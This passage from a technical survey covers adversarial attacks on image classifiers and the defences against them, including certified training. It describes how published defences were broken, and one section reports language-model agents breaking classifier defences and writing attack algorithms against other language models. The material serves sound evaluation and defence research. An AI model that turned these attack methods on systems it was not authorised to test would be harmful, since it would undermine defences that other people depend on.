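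| Ranking | Networks | Average loss against best ordinary network | Average loss against same or similar architecture | Loss of the ten most robust against best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points | 21.2 points |
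| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network is CoCa, which Google trained on billions of captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust networks used no additional data. Comparing networks of the same architecture is fairer, but for 94 of them Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related one. Without those substitutes, the average loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 percentage points.

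The averages also mix old networks with new ones. Bunzel gives an ordinary accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture. The robust version from Carmon and colleagues scores 6.3 points below that figure, and the later one from Wang and colleagues, which used 20 million generated images, scores 3.6 points below it. Robust accuracy rose from 59.53% to 67.31% between the two. More data and longer training have therefore cut the loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost half, but the loss is still large on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

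### Do robust networks see as people do?

Several findings suggest that adversarial training makes networks classify images more as people do. Some of the attacked images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network fooled people in the same way. In earlier experiments on small images designed so that an ordinary network and a robust one would classify them differently, people's answers tended to match the robust network's.

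Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet classifiers in pairs. They gave the two networks in each pair different target classes, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program adjusted the input of an image generator until each network assigned high probability to its own target, producing 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for 168 pictures, so every picture got ten human judgments.

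On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way.

This result is less damning than it sounds. The two networks always give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks has to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one network agreed with people more often than the others, but it didn't. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with a simulation that a network with human-like judgments would have scored about 86%.

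Their test of 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, which is clearly better than chance but below the 81.3% agreement between participants.

These findings are consistent with the networks' measured robustness, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training images, and the generated pictures were not confined to that region. The more robust of the 17 networks did not agree with people noticeably more often than the less robust ones.

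## How adversarially trained classifiers are defeated

An attacker can defeat an adversarially trained classifier by searching more thoroughly within the perturbation budget used in training, or by changing the image in a way that training never covered. Networks trained with plain PGD have held up well against more thorough searches, but many supposed improvements on PGD training have not. All of these networks are vulnerable to changes outside the budget.

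### Variants that lost to AutoAttack

When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, the losses were very uneven. Networks trained with PGD or TRADES mostly lost between two and five points. Much larger losses came from variants that changed how the training images or their labels were made, such as feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning and bilateral adversarial training. These are results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

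| Training method | Clean | Robust, as first reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| PGD, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
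| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |

The last four methods are all less robust than the original PGD training when tested with AutoAttack, although they had seemed to offer higher clean and robust accuracy.

The network trained with adversarial interpolation shows how the cross-entropy loss led to overestimates. Auto-PGD on that loss left the network with 71.40% accuracy. Switching to the ratio of logits lowered this to 49.40%, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 37.54%. The budget and the network were the same each time, so the cross-entropy gradients had misdirected the attack. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the same three attacks gave similar accuracies of 44.75%, 46.03% and 44.28%.

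### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead designed a separate, adaptive attack for each of thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences. Designers already knew they should test their own defences this way, and the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All thirteen defences still lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than a baseline network without the defence.

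Designers had often tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Most used ordinary gradient steps on a better-chosen loss, and none needed a new technique.

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask its gradients. In each layer it keeps only the largest values, the top tenth in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output jumps. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, and the gradient at any point describes only the small region around it.

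The inventors reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this component, measured with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and attacks transferred from an independently trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at every step, which smooths out the jumps and recovers the overall slope. After 100 steps, their attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.16%.

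A ResNet-18 with ordinary components and the same adversarial training would have done far better, so k-winners-take-all had ruined the training. Adversarial training works only if its attack finds adversarial examples. PGD could not find them on this network, so the network trained on nearly harmless images, much as happens after catastrophic overfitting. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Another example is ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its inventors reported 52.8% robust accuracy with adversarial training, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3%.

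Other defences in the study try to detect attacks. *The Odds are Odd* adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change suspiciously. The paper reports that this caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD tends to produce images that the network classifies with unusually high confidence, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produces images unusually close to a class boundary, so both are easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. Matching logits is hard on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work on top of one.

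The weakness can also be very simple. One classifier built from generative models gave answers that varied randomly, and it misclassified even unaltered digits 5–10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

### Additions that made robust networks weaker

Several designers have taken a network that was already robust and added a component to it. On RobustBench, which lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, four such additions follow the same pattern:

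| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, on a CIFAR-10 network from Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

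In every case, the defence appeared to improve robustness when tested with AutoAttack, but a better attack showed that it reduced robustness. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, a step with no useful derivative. Evaluators bypassed this step with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. The neural ODE block solves a differential equation for each image. Evaluators defeated the network with this block by also computing attacks on the original network, without the block, and transferring them to the defended one.

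The k-winners-take-all entry has lost more robust accuracy than any of these. Its inventors reported 52.4% for this version, which uses a DenseNet-121 instead of the ResNet-18. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack combined with one of Auto-PGD reduced it to 7.40%. In the original AutoAttack run, Square Attack alone had left 20.44%, while one of the gradient attacks found no adversarial examples, a common sign of gradient masking.

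### Why plain PGD training holds up

The figures for plain adversarial training have hardly changed. Mądry and colleagues' network had 44.04% robust accuracy when Croce and Hein tested it in 2020, and RobustBench still lists that figure. The entries for TRADES, free training and fast training are also unchanged. Of the 99 networks on the CIFAR-10 list, only five have a best known accuracy more than 0.13 percentage points below their AutoAttack figure. They are the three CIFAR-10 networks in the table above, k-winners-take-all, and one that mixes the outputs of two classifiers.

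Newer attacks have found few additional adversarial examples for networks of this kind. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) improves the choice of target class. AutoAttack targets the incorrect classes with the highest logits, but a class with a slightly lower logit may be easier to reach if its logit rises faster as the image changes. MALT assumes that the network is almost linear over distances about the size of the perturbation budget, and uses this to estimate which classes are closest. It beat AutoAttack on several robust networks and ran more than five times as fast. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, it lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. For a smaller network, the difference was six images.

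Different attacks reduce a classifier trained with plain PGD to nearly the same accuracy, for two reasons. First, the training adds nothing to the network that an attacker could remove or work around. Second, the training attack starts from a random point and computes a fresh gradient at each of several steps. Distorted gradients, the usual failure of one-step training, are much less help against such an attack, so the trained network's gradients still lead to adversarial examples where they exist.

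That agreement is good evidence, though not proof, that the attacks are close to the true worst case. It also doesn't mean that researchers measured their own networks correctly. For example, Rice and colleagues reported 58% robust accuracy for a network that achieves 53.42% under AutoAttack.

### Searching for the smallest change

AutoAttack tests only whether each picture survives at one budget. It doesn't show how much larger a change an attacker would need, or whether a different attack would have done better. Scionis and colleagues addressed both problems with attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network. One run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, since a picture survives any budget smaller than the distance the attack found.

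Scionis and colleagues began with seven such attacks and recorded the smallest change that any of them found for each image. This is the best result the whole collection can achieve, but running all seven attacks takes a lot of computation, so a selection program built combinations that need less. At each step, it gave more computation to the attack that most narrowed the gap to the best result per extra pass through the network. The program chose the combinations using 17 robust networks, and the researchers tested them on 13 others.

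The largest combination uses up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Over the whole curve of accuracy against budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the changes), on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. At the standard budgets the results were closer:

| Norm | Networks on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
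|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest improvements over AutoAttack were on ImageNet networks trained for ℓ∞ but attacked under ℓ2. The accuracy of one such network fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the norm most of the networks were trained for, a different set of attacks with far more freedom gave almost the same figures as AutoAttack. This further supports the published figures for plain adversarial training.

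The method is practical for comparing defences because more computation can only lower a network's curve. If a new network looks worse than an old one after a short test, the full test can't improve its result. The method's main weakness is that all seven attacks follow gradients, so it would overrate a defence like k-winners-take-all, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge.

### Larger budgets and other norms

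*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) sums up the common view that adversarial training remains robust in practice but does not transfer to kinds of change not seen in training. That is roughly right, though some robustness does carry over.

The mildest way for an attack to differ from those used in training is to have a larger budget in the same norm, and even this can change how networks rank. At the standard budget of 8/255, Scionis and colleagues found that a network from Wang and colleagues correctly classified 67.8% of the test pictures under attack, and one from Gowal and colleagues 66.7%. They also measured the area under each network's whole curve of accuracy against budget, as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical network that matches the best in the collection on every picture. Gowal and colleagues' network scored higher on this measure, at 87.7% against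 83.7%, because it resists attacks better at other budgets.

A change of norm can do much more damage. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 from the same evaluation, on 1,000 test pictures, with budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞:

| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
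| Engstrom | ℓ∞ | 4.7% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Zhong | ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The networks trained for ℓ∞ do well under ℓ2 because the ℓ2 budget is small, about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly. On ImageNet the usual ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is larger, and robustness transfers less well. One ImageNet network keeps 39.6% under ℓ∞ at 4/255 but 1.6% under ℓ2.

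An ℓ1 budget of 12 can turn four pixels from black to white. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 distance of about 96, eight times as much, but changes no single value by much. Training against ℓ∞ changes therefore never includes images in which a few pixels are completely wrong.

An ℓ1 attacker doesn't have to concentrate the change in a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget but also capped the change to each value. On ordinary networks, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their success. The effect of a cap varied much more across adversarially trained networks.

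Large changes to single values must matter a good deal when ℓ1 attacks defeat networks trained against ℓ∞. An ℓ1 attack with no cap on the change to each value leaves Wang and colleagues' network wrong on about 90% of pictures. If each change is capped at 8/255, the attack stays within the ℓ∞ budget, where the best known attacks leave the network wrong on only about 32%, including pictures it gets wrong unaltered. Most of the failures under the uncapped attack therefore seem to depend on changes larger than the network saw in training.

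### Rotations, patches and colours

Some changes don't alter what a picture shows but are very large by any of these norms. If an attacker shifts a picture by one pixel, a person would hardly notice, but values along an edge between black and white change by 1, which is 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget. A small rotation is also hard to notice and large by these norms.

An attacker can find a rotation and shift that fool a classifier without using gradients, because only the angle, horizontal distance and vertical distance need to be searched. Trying every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts takes 775 attempts. Logan Engstrom and colleagues attacked networks with this kind of search in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019) and found that training against ℓ∞ changes gave little or no protection.

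A patch attack can change a small area of the picture by any amount. In a well-known demonstration from 2017, a printed sticker placed next to a banana made a classifier label the picture "toaster". On a CIFAR-10 picture, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of the image and contains 75 values. If the attacker changes each value by 0.5 on average, the total change is 37.5, three times the ℓ1 budget.

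Patch attacks are a special case of ℓ0 attacks, which can change a few pixels anywhere in the image by any amount. Scionis and colleagues measured ℓ0 robustness by the area under the curve. Networks trained for ℓ∞ scored between 8.4% and 41.2%, and the network trained on three norms scored 64.6%. The better of the two networks trained for ℓ0 scored 72.2%, but it has no robustness under ℓ∞, as the table above shows.

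Colour changes affect the whole picture. Brightening it by a tenth of the full range moves every pixel value by 25.5/255, three times the usual budget. Attackers have also shifted hue and saturation, and overlaid textures such as snow or wood grain, choosing the pattern that harms the classifier most. AutoAttack includes none of these, and neither do the combinations that Scionis and colleagues built, although they list patches and changes of this kind as possible additions. A high RobustBench ranking therefore doesn't show whether a classifier resists them.

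### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of change. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed two versions in 2019. Both attack each image separately under every norm. One then trains on the attacked version with the highest loss, and the other trains on all of them. With three norms and seven attack steps for each, a batch needs at least 22 pairs of forward and backward passes through the network, compared with 8 for ordinary PGD training.

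Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter combined the norms in a single attack in 2020. At each step, their method computes one gradient, works out the best step under each norm, and takes the one that raises the loss most. This saves gradient computations and lets the attack switch norms between steps.

In the table, the Maini network is 35.6 points more accurate under ℓ1 attacks than the Engstrom network, which trained on ℓ∞ alone, but 15.5 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks. This is only a rough estimate of the tradeoff from this kind of training, because the two networks differ in other ways as well. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflict between norms is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. If a network relies on features that an ℓ∞ attacker can't change, an ℓ1 attacker may be able to change those same features.

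If the attacker can choose any of the three norms, a network's robust accuracy is at most its lowest figure in the table. That limit is 10.4% for Wang and colleagues' network and 36.0% for Maini's.

The Rade network beats the Maini network under all three norms, even though it was trained on ℓ2 alone, and its limit is 43.6%. It is newer and was probably trained with extra images, as the related ℓ∞ networks on RobustBench were. Better training in general seems to have helped against several norms at least as much as training on all of them did. Training on several norms still helps at larger budgets. Under ℓ2, the Maini network is more than 11 points behind Wang and colleagues' network at the standard budget, but overtakes it as the budget grows.

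### Can language models find the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one requires a person who has studied the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), a group that included some of the same researchers, later tested whether language-model agents could break a collection of published image-classifier defences in *AutoAdvExBench*.

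The search started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 from a self-study course whose teachers had rewritten known defences to be short and easy to analyse.

An agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual ℓ∞ budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and extends that attack to many steps.

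Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. Its one-step attack worked on 13 and its multi-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. When a multi-step attack failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the remedy. Giving it the published paper showing how to break the defence made no significant difference.

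The agents were therefore failing mostly at software engineering, where models have improved quickly. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much better at long programming tasks, so they would probably break more of both.

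Scores on the benchmark may never reach 100%, because Carlini and colleagues kept one or a few examples of plain adversarial training in its collection. Under the best known attack, Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy, just over half its clean accuracy of 87.14%, so it would count as unbroken under the benchmark's rule.

Agents have since designed new attacks rather than only repeating known ones, though not yet on image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), language-model agents wrote and tested attack algorithms against other language models, and these algorithms outperformed all of the 30-plus existing methods compared. The agents could do this because each attempt produced a score to improve on. Robust accuracy provides a similar score for attacks on image classifiers, so the claim that adaptive attacks always need a human expert looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

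## Certified training with bounds on the worst case

A verifier can rarely prove that no attack would succeed against an adversarially trained network, even when every known attack fails. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a budget of 2/255. The network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Certified training produces networks that are easier to verify, usually by lowering an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

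### What a verifier proves

A classifier picks the correct class y when its logit is higher than every other logit. The margin over another class i is the difference zᵧ − zᵢ. A verifier tries to show that the smallest margin anywhere within the budget is still positive:

min [ zᵧ(x + δ) − zᵢ(x + δ) ] > 0, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and all classes i ≠ y

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a proof shows only that an answer is stable. If a classifier confidently mislabels an image, it can also be proven to mislabel every image near it. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly and that answer is proven stable.

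Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the answer is stable or produces an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier can also return "unknown" because it computes only a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves stability, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

Most of the networks in this work use the function ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which replaces negative values with zero. Each ReLU therefore has two states, depending on the sign of its input. If the state of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear function and its smallest margin is easy to compute. But an attacker can often switch a ReLU's state, and 50 such ReLUs have up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of states.

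Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their proof relies on the fact that ReLUs can compute logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. That is a logical "or", and 1 − a is a logical "not". A network built from these parts can check whether a set of true-or-false values meets a long list of conditions. Asking whether any input makes the network report success is then the same as asking whether the conditions can all hold at once. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. (A few extra ReLUs deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can be fast on every network.

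### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest incomplete verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries limits on every value from layer to layer. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs have centres c and can each move by up to r in either direction, the outputs have

centre c′ = Wc + b and radius r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix with the minus signs removed. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

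The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) are exact for a single output of a single affine layer. The error comes from combining outputs, because IBP treats them as if they could all reach their worst values at once.

Take an image with only two values, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and a budget of 0.1, so that each can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the network's margin is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 4·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1

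On the unaltered image the margin is 0.9. IBP finds that x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and that x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLU leaves the limits of the sum unchanged and turns those of the difference into 0 and 0.2. The lower limit on the margin is therefore

0.8 − 4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1

and IBP cannot certify the image. The image is robust all the same. The worst change an attacker can make is x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, which gives a margin of 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1. For the margin to reach −0.1, the sum would have to be 0.8, which needs x₁ = 0.4, while the difference would have to be 0.2, which needs x₁ = 0.6.

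### Linear bounds and branch and bound

A verifier can avoid this mistake by keeping track of how each value depends on the original inputs. The CROWN method does so by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. When its input v lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(v) never rises above the line 0.5v + 0.1. Using this line for the difference in the example gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 4·(0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1) − 0.1 = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5

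The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.1. CROWN therefore finds the exact answer here and certifies the image. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so the bound can be negative even for a robust image.

The verifier α,β-CROWN closes these gaps with a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute a linear bound on the margin. The lower line for a ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1 when the input may have either sign. These slopes are the α in the name, and the verifier adjusts them by gradient steps to raise the bound.
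2. If the bound is still negative, choose a ReLU whose state is uncertain and split the problem in two. One subproblem assumes that the ReLU's input is positive or zero, and the other that it is negative or zero. The ReLU is exactly linear in both.
3. Compute a new bound for each subproblem. Each split adds a condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, and the β in the name are penalties on images that break it. The verifier adjusts these as well.
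4. Close every subproblem whose bound is positive and split the others again. When none is left, the verifier has certified the image.

Splitting the example on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives two linear problems. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is −3x₁ + 5x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.7. Both lower bounds are positive, so the image is robust.

Because the number of subproblems can double with every round of splitting, evaluators set a time limit for each image, often 600 or 1,000 seconds, and count unfinished images as not certified. De Palma's longest training runs, on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, took about four days, and verifying those networks took about twelve days. Much of this verification time may be unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*,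 cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and got the same ranking of the best networks. For one training method, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Turning a bound into a loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the margins mᵢ over the wrong classes:

L = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

A smaller margin always means a larger loss, so replacing each margin with its IBP lower limit gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the example above has two classes, the loss is 0.34 on the unaltered image and 0.64 at the true worst case, and the IBP bound is 0.74. Gradients pass through the IBP calculation as they do through an ordinary network, so training can lower the bound directly. If the bound for an image is low enough, the network is provably robust on that image.

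Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang trained one of the first networks with a certified bound on the worst case in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They computed the bound for networks with one hidden layer using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise the error above 35%. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter handled deeper networks the same year by replacing each uncertain ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph. They lowered the guaranteed limit on the same task to 5.8%.

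Sven Gowal and colleagues then trained networks with plain IBP, which takes much less computation. Training is unstable if it starts at the full budget, because an untrained network's limits are too wide. They therefore raised the budget from zero over hundreds of epochs while shifting weight from the clean loss to the IBP loss. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses IBP for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output, then gradually moves to pure IBP. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights that keep the limits from widening too fast from layer to layer. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, IBP now reaches a certified accuracy of 98.26% on the MNIST task, or a guaranteed error of at most 1.74%.

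### Why looser bounds often train better

Networks trained with tighter relaxations have usually had lower certified accuracy than networks trained with IBP, even though tighter bounds certify more images on a given network.

Nikola Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. Tighter relaxations can make it jump, or change very quickly, when the weights change slightly. For example, CROWN usually gives a ReLU's lower line a slope of 1 if the input's upper bound is further from zero than its lower bound, and a slope of 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and abruptly alter the resulting bound. IBP bounds change continuously, so their gradients guide training better.

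Yuhao Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP makes IBP more accurate on the resulting network, which other relaxations do not achieve. In the two-value example, IBP went wrong because the worst sum occurs at a low x₁ and the worst difference at a high one. IBP is exact for networks with no such conflicts. Training on the IBP loss penalises the conflicts, but it also rules out many useful functions, which probably explains much of the clean accuracy that IBP-trained networks lose.

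Tighter bounds sometimes give better results, however. Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned CROWN-IBP and IBP on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, CROWN-IBP had a certified accuracy of 60.94%, against 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255 it was slightly behind, with 34.41% against 35.35%. The best settings for CROWN-IBP kept substantial weight on the linear bounds at the smaller budget and almost none at the larger one. De Palma also notes that networks trained with tight relaxations can in principle represent more functions, and that researchers are looking for ways to make them easier to train.

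### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods train on a loss between the one that PGD finds and the IBP bound. This loss may fall below the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier produces the proofs after training.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs IBP on a small part of the budget. It first attacks the image, then places a smaller box around the adversarial example, within the original budget. In the two-value example, the attack finds x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. A box half as wide covers x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5. IBP on this box gives a lower limit of 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0, halfway between the true minimum and the original IBP limit.

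TAPS splits the network in two. It uses IBP to bound the outputs of the earlier layers, then uses PGD through the later layers to search within those bounds for the values that maximise the loss. IBP overestimates the range of possible values, while PGD may miss the worst of them, so the two errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's smaller box.

MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average of the two losses:

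L = (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP

With α = 0.5, the example has a loss of 0.69. CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the margins before computing the loss and gives almost the same result.

De Palma and others had earlier described what the losses in these methods have in common and called them expressive. An expressive loss has a setting α, and as α goes from 0 to 1, the loss rises continuously from the attack loss to the bound. The trainer can therefore use α to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for easier verification.

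The best settings depend heavily on the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma used α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP and gave SABR a box only 1% as wide as the full budget. At 8/255, α rose to 0.5 and the box width to 70%. A little IBP training is enough for a small budget because branch and bound can close the remaining gaps after training. With a large budget, the gaps are apparently too wide for the verifier, and the network needs much more IBP training.

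### What certified training achieves

Kaulen and colleagues retuned four methods with an automatic search of 300 training runs per method on each task. In the table, TAPS stands for the better of TAPS and STAPS. The TAPS and SortNet results come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. All the methods except SortNet use ReLU networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
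|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

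Mixing attacks with bounds works well at the two smaller budgets, where MTL-IBP beats plain IBP by about nine points of certified accuracy on both tasks and also has higher clean accuracy. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, but other SABR settings reached 81.96% clean accuracy at 2/255, with 64.11% certified.

At 8/255, all the ReLU methods are within a point of each other in certified accuracy. De Palma trained MTL-IBP four times and got an average of 35.06%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.47 points, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance. Newer methods have raised clean accuracy by a few points, but certified accuracy has hardly changed since IBP training began. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this budget.

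Published comparisons have also exaggerated progress because the older methods were poorly tuned. Better tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 from 67.60% to 76.33% and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%.

Even the retuned figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they set aside a fifth of the training images for this instead, the networks did worse on the test set. Part of that drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but choosing settings on the test set is bound to inflate the results to some degree.

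Certified training remains difficult on larger and more varied datasets. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a budget of 1/255, De Palma's CC-IBP networks averaged 26.41% clean accuracy and 13.56% certified accuracy. Some methods, such as CC-Dist and AD-CERT, add an adversarially trained teacher to losses of this kind.

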